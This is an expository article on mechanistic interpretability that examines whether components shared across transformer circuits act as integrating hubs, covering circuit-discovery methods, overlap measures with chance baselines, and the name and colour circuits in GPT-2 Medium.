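# Hub components shared across circuits in transformer models

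## Circuits, shared components and the idea of an integrating core

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output by studying its internal parts. Most of the work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Researchers usually pick one task that a model does reliably, such as adding two numbers or continuing a repeated phrase, and look for the small set of internal parts that performs it, called a circuit.

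Researchers have now identified enough circuits in transformers to compare them, and some of the same components appear in several. The mundane explanation is that these components perform basic operations that every computation depends on. A more ambitious explanation is that they form an integrating core, similar to the small, densely connected core that, according to several theories in neuroscience, lets specialised brain processes work together. Judging whether a transformer has such a core requires knowing what its components are and what it means for two circuits to share one.

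### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream begins as a vector for the token itself, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

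$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Unroll it, and the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything that earlier parts have written. That additivity is what makes circuit research practical, because an experimenter can take out one part's contribution and watch what happens downstream.

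Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that separate weights determine which positions a head reads from and what it copies from them. Each layer has many heads running in parallel, and GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, has 144 in total.

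The other main part of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. It processes each token position separately, projecting the vector into a much wider space of artificial neurons, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back. Any information it uses from elsewhere in the text must therefore have come through an attention head first. Barez and colleagues associate MLP blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts. In circuit studies, "component" usually means one attention head or one whole MLP block.

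Researchers can also cut the model along other lines. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept, such as "this sentence is a question". The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $\mathbf{z}$ from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$\mathbf{z} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

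Here the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and the strengths $f_i$ are mostly zero. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the attention layers of GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at once, depending on the layer. A person then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and tries to name the feature. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features stand in for the block's computation.

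### Circuits and how to test them

A model's computational graph has a node for every component and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph causally responsible for a behaviour. The nodes can be components, single neurons or features.

Researchers mostly use two kinds of experiment, ablation and activation patching, to test whether a component causally affects a model's output. Suppose a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In ablation, the experimenter runs the prompt with one attention head's output set to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely. If it does, the answer depended on that head. Activation patching uses a second prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The experimenter records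 the head's activation on this prompt and substitutes it into the Colosseum run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the head was carrying information about which landmark the sentence names.

Ablation and patching can give different results for the same head. Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and require a city as the answer. A head that helps detect any of these shared features will behave almost identically in the two runs, so patching it changes almost nothing. Ablating it could still ruin the answer. General-purpose parts therefore appear more important under ablation than under patching between closely matched prompts. This difference is relevant to any study reporting that some part matters for everything.

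A null result from ablation also needs careful interpretation, because a component may do a job in the intact model that backups take over when it is ablated. One example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, many such heads arise in parallel, and when an experimenter ablates the strongest, weaker ones can take over with almost no loss of accuracy.

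### How one head can serve unrelated purposes

Models appear to fit far more than a thousand features into a stream with a thousand dimensions by giving the features overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement known as superposition. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) traces this to sparsity, meaning that only a small fraction of the possible features are active at any moment, so collisions are rare enough to tolerate. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have already written to the stream as it has dimensions, and as many again have yet to read from it.

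One consequence is polysemanticity, where a single neuron or head responds to several unrelated things. This seems to be normal for attention heads. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most attributable to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. They judged this by eye, from few features per head, so the figure is rough, but it would have to be far too high for heads to normally have one role. Heads can be too small a unit of analysis as well as too large. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), about 25% of the attention units that the method learned were spread over several heads.

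When the same head appears in circuits for arithmetic and for answering a colour question, the two tasks may use different directions in its output and share no computation. Ablation won't reveal this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the experimenter learns that the head is important but not what it does. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also cautions that a head which several tasks reuse may produce distinct outputs in each.

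Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using prompts that state which arrows are present in a tiny graph with points A, B and C. They kept the graph facts the same and changed only the instruction, which asked either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether an arrow runs directly from A to C. They then nudged the output of a chosen head and measured the response later in the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled one head's influence on a late head (from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their scale), while its influence on a head in between went from −0.0145 to roughly zero.

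They then left the written instruction unchanged and edited an early activation in two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, so that each model answered about a different fact from the one the prompt asked for. The same later heads began responding to the new fact. To check whether the connections between heads had changed too, Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how an earlier head drives a later one, once with the edit and once without. Compared with using the average of the two estimates, using the one for the matching condition reduced the error in predicting the later head's response by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

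These heads have fixed weights but do different work in different tasks. The experiment does not show whether each head contains two separate mechanisms or one flexible mechanism that takes the task as an input. The hub idea holds only if the mechanism is flexible.

### The global workspace and the connective core

The idea of an integrating core comes from theories of the brain. The psychologist Bernard Baars built global workspace theory to explain why conscious capacity is so small when the brain is a vast collection of specialised networks, all running at once and mostly outside awareness (*In the Theatre of Consciousness*, 1997). People can hold about seven unrelated items in working memory and follow only one of two simultaneous stories. Baars proposes that this limited capacity makes wide access possible, with whatever is conscious being broadcast to many specialised networks that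 otherwise work separately. Baars and Franklin (2003) add to the theory's basic assumptions that the workspace can also integrate many competing and cooperating inputs.

In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London asked what kind of wiring could support this. He starts with clever animals, such as a bird named Betty that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food from the bottom of a tube. Betty seems to have combined her experience of bending things with her experience of using tools to get food, which she had not done before. Shanahan calls a temporary alliance of brain processes like this a coalition. The difficulty is to explain how coalitions can form when the wiring was not set up for them in advance. Linking every group of neurons directly to every potential partner would take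 too much wiring.

Shanahan's solution is the connective core, a small set of hubs that are central to the whole network and richly connected to one another. A node is a hub if it has far more connections than most, or if many of the shortest paths through the network cross it. Some hubs matter only within their own module, while others, which he calls connector hubs, link different modules. He gives the core three roles. It broadcasts, because activity there can influence a large part of the forebrain within a few steps. It couples processes, since any two of them can affect each other through the core without a direct connection. It is also where coalitions compete. The core has limited capacity, and the winning coalition shuts out the others until it breaks up and another replaces it.

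The anatomical evidence supports the theory fairly well. Wiring maps of the human, macaque and cat brain all show a central core of hubs. In a later overview, *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, Shanahan reports that a 2013 map of the pigeon brain also showed one, as the theory had predicted. The theory makes the further claim that new coalitions form through the core. In 2012 Shanahan still called this a hypothesis and noted that existing computer models of the workspace did not address coalition formation.

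Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing the core is. Shanahan identifies it with a particular set of brain regions, whereas Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, deny that the workspace can sit in any single anatomical hub. They describe a "functional hub", a capacity for binding signals together and broadcasting them, which can arise in different regions of the cortex and thalamus from one moment to the next. Each broadcast lasts perhaps 100 to 200 milliseconds. This disagreement matters a good deal when searching a transformer, because keeping only the components shared by the circuits for many tasks could find a fixed core but would miss a role that different components take on in turn.

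### What a counterpart in a transformer would have to do

A transformer's residual stream already provides part of what hubs provide in the brain. It is a common channel through which any component can in principle influence any component in a later layer. A wiring map like the one that revealed the pigeon's core would therefore not help identify hubs, since it would show nearly everything connected to nearly everything downstream. Hubs might instead be distinguished by which of the possible connections carry information that changes later computation. The stream itself cannot be the hub because, as Elhage and colleagues say, it does no processing of its own.

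A transformer's counterpart to the connective core would have to take in results from several specialised parts and pass them on in a form that many later parts use. What it carries would have to change with the task, because the core exists to let unforeseen combinations form. An attention head could gather results directly from other positions, while an MLP block could use only what heads had already brought to its position. Competition is harder to map onto a transformer. The residual stream is crowded, so some competition for space is plausible, but it need not produce a single winner.

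Other features of the brain theories have no good equivalent in language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for a workspace among the directions in a model's activations that dispose it to say particular words, acknowledges this. A language model has no obviously separate input processors, and its broadcast happens within one forward pass, without the brain's recurrent loops, so a late component can't send anything back to an early one within that pass. The resemblance is functional and doesn't imply anything about subjective experience.

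### Three readings of a shared component

Li and Subramani observe that earlier comparisons of circuits took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, and they give other explanations for why circuits share components.

The tasks may run the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a fairly clear example. Its circuits for different frequency bands share a core with a disproportionate number of induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them, as one would expect if the bands shared a copying procedure. An intervention that carries over from one task to another is stronger evidence. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse whatever appears in the prompt. Searches on different relation tasks returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a component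 whose effect transferred across semantic families. Counting the heads in common would therefore have understated what those tasks share.

The component may instead do general upkeep. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks may store knowledge, map tokens into a usable form and adjust information about position, and any later computation relies on all three. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by reading what is there and writing its negative. Such a component could be indispensable to every task the model performs without integrating anything.

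Alternatively, a shared component may contain separate mechanisms that look like one only because the researcher treated a whole head or block as a single unit. If so, different tasks should rely on different smaller units within it, such as neurons or features.

A single set of shared components could include some of all three kinds. A hub in Shanahan's sense doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Like upkeep, it would serve unrelated tasks, and like a coarse unit, its content would vary from task to task. But it would always perform the same operation, gathering information and passing it on, even when the tasks had no other step in common.

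### Three tests for a hub

The three tests used in later sections are this reference's own, though each has forerunners in the literature.

Recurrence means that the part appears in the circuits of unrelated tasks. How the tasks are related matters more than how many there are. Five tasks that all involve copying a word from earlier in the prompt may share a part because they all copy. If addition and school science questions share a part, the overlap is harder to explain by a common procedure.

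Necessity asks whether removing the part does more damage than removing a comparable part would. Any model gets worse if one takes away enough of it, so a drop in accuracy means little without a control. Li and Subramani draw a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks, and compute

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

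Suppose a model scores 80% when intact, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit. Necessity is then (60 − 20) / 80, or 0.5. If removing the random set also lowered the score to 20%, necessity would be zero, despite the 60-point drop from removing the circuit.

To count as integrating, a component must draw on many sources, influence many targets and carry content that varies with the task. A block that writes positional information may reach many targets but carry much the same content every time. The heads that Mohapatra and Bassett tracked carry different content in different tasks, but so would a head with two unrelated mechanisms, so this variation alone does not establish integration.

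A component that only does upkeep can recur across circuits and be necessary to them, so no amount of evidence for recurrence and necessity can establish that a component is a hub. Failing either test does not rule out a hub. A component with a good backup will seem unnecessary even if it normally does the work, and a core of the kind Baars and colleagues describe, whose functions move from place to place, could fail the recurrence test while still doing everything the theory requires.

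## How the overlap between two circuits is measured

To measure the overlap between two circuits, researchers usually score every component by its effect on the answer in each task, keep the highest-scoring components as that task's circuit, and compare the two sets. Their choices in this procedure affect which components count as part of each circuit, so they can raise or lower the measured overlap without any change to the model.

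### Scoring a component

Activation patching leaves an ambiguity. If swapping a head's output changes the answer, the head may have acted on the answer directly or through some later head. Path patching separates these routes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used it on GPT-2 Medium. In one of their tasks, indirect object identification, a prompt mentions Matthew and Robert and ends "Robert gave a ring to", so the model should say "Matthew". A second prompt makes Matthew the giver, which flips the answer. Measuring how one head (the sender) affects a later head (the receiver) takes four runs of the model:

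1. Run the first prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the second prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the second prompt again, but give the sender its output from the first prompt. Hold the other later heads at their saved values and let only the receiver recompute.
4. Run the second prompt once more with the receiver's recomputed value inserted, and measure how far the model's preference between the two names has moved.

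The preference is a difference in logits, the raw scores a model gives to candidate tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Merullo and colleagues worked backwards, first finding the heads that act directly on the output and then the heads that act on those. In their main comparison they let the MLP blocks recompute freely and did not treat them as nodes, so the overlap they report covers only attention heads.

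Path patching is slow because each edge needs its own intervention, and GPT-2 Small alone has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges together. The gradient at a component is the rate at which the score of the right answer would change if the component's activation moved slightly. Multiplying this gradient by the difference in activation between the two prompts gives an estimate of the effect of patching.

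The estimate fails when the gradient is nearly flat at the original prompt, for instance because the model is already certain of its answer. A component can then matter a great deal and still score close to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Li and Subramani write the score of a component $c$ as

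$$\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the altered one, $z$ and $z'$ are their token vectors, $a_c$ is the component's activation, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The number of steps $m$ is usually 5. The original version scores edges and takes the gradient at the input of the receiving component. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with those from real patching.

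Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the difference in activation and replaces the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that starts at the output and passes credit back through the layers, with rules meant to keep the total constant:

$$\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(x_{\text{patch}}) - a_c(x_{\text{original}})\big)^{\top}\rho_c$$

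The coefficient $\rho_c$ is in effect a gradient computed with some quantities frozen, notably the attention weights and the normalisation scale. On indirect object identification, RelP scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for the plain gradient method. That test did not include EAP-IG.

RelP freezes the attention weights, so its scores leave out any effect a component has on where later heads attend. Path patching can measure that effect, since the experimenter can choose a later head's queries as the receiver. A component that mainly directs attention could therefore rank high as a hub under path patching and low under RelP.

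### From scores to a circuit

Scores vary continuously, so somebody has to draw a line. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, the lowest threshold that took in the heads they had identified for both of their tasks. Li and Subramani draw the line twice. They first take the top $K$% of components on each single prompt, which gives a small circuit $C_i$ for prompt $i$. The task's circuit then consists of the components that appear in at least a share $P$ of those:

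$$S_P = \Big\{\, c \;:\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \,\Big\}$$

Their main results use $K = 10$ and $P = 50\%$.

Hanna and colleagues build a circuit backwards from the output, adding at each step the edge with the highest absolute score that leads into a component already in the circuit. They ignore the score's sign because a component that pushes against the right answer also affects the model's behavior. To compare tasks, they use the smallest circuit they found that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance.

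Choosing a fixed percentage of components always returns a circuit, even for a task on which no component stands out. It also builds in some overlap, which grows with the percentage until, at $K = 100$, any two circuits are identical. A performance threshold avoids this but produces circuits of very different sizes, which makes them harder to compare.

### Counting the shared parts

The standard measure is the Jaccard index. For circuits $A$ and $B$, taken as sets of nodes,

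$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 when the circuits are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The same formula applies to edges, with the sets of edges $E_A$ and $E_B$ in place of the nodes. When both circuits are top-$K$ lists of equal length (with $K$ now a number of parts instead of a percentage), some studies report the shared fraction:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{K}$$

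The parts being compared can be nodes or edges. The shared fraction $s$ and the Jaccard index $J$ give different numbers for the same overlap. For two circuits of equal size, $J = s/(2-s)$, so two lists of 15 heads with 10 in common have a shared fraction of 0.67 and a Jaccard index of 0.5. Readers who compare figures across papers have to check which measure each paper uses.

A difference in size between two circuits also lowers the Jaccard index. If all 10 components of one circuit are among the 40 components of another, the index is only 0.25.

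Edges usually overlap much less than nodes. Across nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of at least about 0.25 for every pair, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Two circuits can contain the same components but connect them differently, so edge overlap is usually the stricter and better test of a common mechanism. Hubs are harder to judge this way, because a hub that takes input from different sources in different tasks would produce high node overlap and low edge overlap, but so would a component that contains several unrelated mechanisms.

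### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose a model has $N$ components, and two circuits of $n_1$ and $n_2$ components come from independent random draws. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that they share exactly $k$:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n_2}{k}\binom{N-n_2}{n_1-k}}{\binom{N}{n_1}}, \qquad \text{expected overlap} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}$$

Adding up the probabilities for the observed overlap and everything above it gives a significance level.

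*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a study of why models agree with users' mistakes, sets $K$ to the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Chance overlap is then about one head in any model. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so $K$ is 15 and the chance overlap is 15²/208, or about 1.1 heads. Pandey points out that when overlap is reported as a multiple of chance, the multiple grows with the size of the model. Its maximum is roughly $K$, or about 14 for Gemma 2 2B and about 71 for a model with 5,120 heads. The shared fraction does not have this problem.

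A more serious weakness is the assumption that every component is equally likely to be chosen. If important heads for any task tend to sit in the same few layers, two circuits will overlap more than the formula predicts without sharing anything specific. Pandey's stricter null shuffles the labels of heads only within each layer, so that each layer keeps its share of important heads. The same reasoning applies to the type of component. With groups $g$ (layers, or heads and MLP blocks), the expected overlap becomes

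$$\sum_g \frac{n_{1,g}\,n_{2,g}}{N_g}$$

Two calculations, both this reference's own arithmetic, show how much the choice of null can matter.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in all. The two circuits that Merullo and colleagues compared contain 29 and 28 heads and share 25. Their union has 29 + 28 − 25 = 32 heads, so the Jaccard index is 25/32, or 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 2.1 heads on average (29 × 28 / 384), giving a Jaccard index near 0.04. Even if both circuits were confined to the same 12 layers, the expected overlap would be only 4.2 heads, so no adjustment for layers could plausibly explain an overlap of 25.

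Gemma 2 2B has 234 components: 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani took the top 10% under EAP-IG, the selection on an average prompt held between 20 and 24 MLP blocks, depending on the task, and no more than four heads. If two circuits each consisted of only 22 MLP blocks, their expected overlap under the simple null would be 22 × 22 / 234, or about 2.1 components, for a Jaccard index of 0.05. If the null also matches component type, the expected overlap rises to 22 × 22 / 26, or 18.6 blocks. The union is then 44 − 18.6 = 25.4 blocks, for a Jaccard index of about 0.73. The index can't fall below 0.69, because two sets of 22 blocks drawn from 26 must have at least 18 in common.

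An observed index of 0.75 would thus seem to be overwhelming evidence of sharing under the first null but no evidence of it under the second. The index would be that high because the method selects MLP blocks. One likely reason it selects them is that an MLP block does a whole sublayer's work in a single node, while the attention sublayer's work is split among eight heads.

### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

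Researchers can also skip the counting and ask what happens to task A when they remove task B's circuit. Li and Subramani define the resulting drop in accuracy as

$$\Delta_A^B = \text{acc}_A(\text{intact}) - \text{acc}_A(\text{without } B\text{'s circuit})$$

and compare the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the circuits of the other tasks. With $T$ tasks, the specificity gap is

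$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 70 points without its own circuit and an average of 65 points without another task's circuit, the gap is 5 points. The addition circuit is then barely specific to addition. A large gap would mean that the circuit contains something the other tasks don't need.

The gap can also be near zero because removing either circuit reduces accuracy to nothing, whatever the circuits contain. The size-matched control from the necessity test can reveal this. If removing the control does equally severe damage, the experiment has taken out too much of the model. Li and Subramani also divide each pair of circuits into the shared core, the components found only in A's circuit, and those found only in B's. They ablate each set separately to see which ones account for the damage, which a single gap cannot show.

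Circuits like those in Gemma 2 2B can leave too few components outside them to build a control that matches in both size and type. If a circuit contains 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, only four remain to draw from. Necessity figures for circuits made up almost entirely of MLP blocks are therefore less reliable than the others.

The choice of ablation method matters fairly little. Setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state it never normally enters, which could itself lower accuracy. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with average activations instead of zeros. For circuits made of whole components, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97.

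### Overlap and faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues argued that a new discovery method should be judged by the faithfulness of its circuit, because faithfulness is the reason a circuit is worth studying. They rejected the test that was common in 2024, which was how closely the circuit matched one that researchers had worked out by hand. To measure faithfulness, they keep the circuit's edges as they are and give every other edge its activation from the altered prompt. If $b$ is the whole model's performance on the original prompts, $b'$ its performance on the altered ones and $m$ the performance with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $(m-b')/(b-b')$. A value of 1 means the circuit alone behaves like the full model.

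High overlap did not guarantee faithfulness. The smallest edge attribution patching (EAP) circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of zero. A single missing edge can be enough to make a circuit fail. On subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet"), EAP's circuit overlapped heavily with one built from real activation patching but still failed, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

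Each task's circuit was then run on the other tasks. Node overlap and faithfulness across tasks correlated at 0.86, but much of that correlation came from pairs with almost no overlap or almost complete overlap. Overlap predicted little for pairs in the middle range. For example, the circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both results by itself. The category circuit was also much larger, which probably helped it perform better on other tasks.

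Running one task's circuit on another task tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the second task, while cross-ablation (ablating the circuit and measuring performance on the second task) tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results because backup components can compensate for ablated ones, so a strong claim about sharing would need both.

### How stable discovered circuits are

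These comparisons are reliable only if a second search for the same circuit would return roughly the same parts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three standard tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled each dataset 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. The edges of the resulting circuits had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.56 they measured.

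Some of the variation is real, because the effect of a typical edge still varied between prompts by about half its average size when measured exactly, with no gradient approximation. EAP's estimates varied by more than their average. In one Llama model, changing two EAP-IG settings, how it combined scores across prompts and which activations it used as replacements, produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was 0.09. This low figure is less concerning because the circuits compared had between 3 and 33 parts, so a few borderline parts can change the index a lot, and because some of the circuits reproduced the full model's answers poorly.

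Better scoring helps somewhat. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even though an activation may barely move in one step and jump in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the distance the activation actually travels:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\big)$$

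where $M$ measures the model's preference for the right answer, $x^k$ is the $k$-th blend of the prompts and $a^k$ the activation there. Circuits from resampled data then agreed at least as well as before, and often better.

Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. This does not necessarily contradict the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases, since they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement task. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that "the circuit for a task" may be an average over several different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to the standard workflow, which averages scores over all examples without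 checking whether the model processes them in the same way.

Different circuits can also describe one computation equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the model, a single task can have circuits with no parts in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports less extreme differences in five real models. Repeated searches on a word-copying task returned different edges, but the circuits worked on one another's inputs, and a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. The paper recommends running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. It also warns against the common shortcut of testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components preserved, instead of only the selected ones. This shortcut inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

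Random instability mostly lowers measured overlap, because a component that one search happens to miss will look unshared. A bias towards certain kinds of component raises it. A cross-task index should therefore be compared with both the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated searches on the same task. The choice of method is a third source of variation, and potentially the largest. In Li and Subramani's results, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

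## Two tasks in GPT-2: naming a person and naming a colour

By 2023 researchers had analysed several circuits, each for one narrow task, and critics objected that this revealed little about the rest of the model. If every task had its own circuit, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo and colleagues ran the first detailed test of whether a model reuses its circuits. They took the circuit for indirect object identification, the best-studied at the time, and measured how much of it GPT-2 Medium also uses to answer questions about colours.

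In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, where 26 attention heads of seven kinds together do most of the task. They summarised the procedure as listing the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 Small did poorly on the colour questions, so Merullo and colleagues moved to GPT-2 Medium. They first traced the name circuit again there and found the same kinds of heads.

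### One sentence through the indirect-object circuit

The prompt is the one from the previous section. It names Matthew and then Robert, and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The model should continue with "Matthew".

The circuit starts at the second "Robert", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Robert" and induction heads attend to the word just after it. Both kinds of head write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where it occurred.

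At the last word, "to", three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, where 12.3 means head 3 in layer 12) attend to the second "Robert" and pick up that signal. Their output enters the queries of later heads and makes those heads attend less to "Robert". In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues separated this signal into the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and found that the position had the larger effect.

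The mover heads come next, chiefly 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. A mover head attends to an earlier token and raises that token's score as the next word. The inhibition signal steers it away from "Robert", so it attends mostly to "Matthew" and copies that. To check that the movers in GPT-2 Small copy names, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

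GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, 19.1, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. It attends to the second "Robert" and has the largest direct effect on the answer of any head in the circuit. Its counterparts in GPT-2 Small attend to the correct name and lower its score instead. Wang and colleagues guessed that this makes the model less confident and so limits the penalty when it is wrong.

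### One question through the colour circuit

The colour prompt contains a solved example, then a new description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three.

The colour circuit begins and ends like the name circuit. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads attend back to the first "pencil" or the word after it. Finally, mover heads attend to the colour words and copy the one that gets the most attention. Head 15.14 supplies 28% of the model's preference for the right colour, and head 16.15 supplies 13%.

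The middle step differs in the colour task, where three content-gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mostly to the words "pencil" and "colour", and pass this information to the movers' queries. This directs the movers towards the item to copy, whereas the inhibition heads in the name task direct them away from a repeated name.

To confirm this, Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%, so the content gatherers seem to carry nearly all the information about which object the question concerns. Blocking their attention to "pencil" alone produced the drop. Blocking their attention to "colour" did not lower accuracy, presumably because the solved example already shows that the answer should be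 a colour.

### What the two circuits share

The two circuits share 25 of their 32 heads (78%), far more than chance would produce. Only the name circuit uses the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, and only the colour circuit uses the three content gatherers. Some shared heads matter more in one task than in the other. Head 18.5 is much more important for names than for colours, while head 15.14 is the most important mover for colours.

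The 78% overlap is high partly because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task, which they knew from earlier work, for its apparent similarity to the name task. Both seemed to need the same strategy of picking one item from a list of candidates. The figure therefore shows how much two similar tasks can share, and would be a poor estimate for two tasks chosen at random.

The comparison also left out MLP blocks, which matter for naming a person. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did this task well when they removed any single MLP block after the first layer, but removing all of those blocks at once destroyed its performance. The two tasks might share those blocks too, or use them quite differently.

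Merullo and colleagues contrasted their result with a GPT-2 Small circuit described in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). This circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The last few MLP blocks do most of the comparing by raising the scores of the later years. In GPT-2 Small, the greater-than circuit and the name circuit share essentially no heads or behaviours.

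They then traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 Medium and found a little more overlap. Of its 18 components, three also belong to the name circuit and four to the colour circuit. The three shared with the name circuit are induction heads, which fetch the starting year. A fourth task, naming a country's capital, falls in between. Four of its 16 components appear in both the name and the colour circuits. All four are mover heads, which copy the capital from the representation that early MLP blocks build at the country's name.

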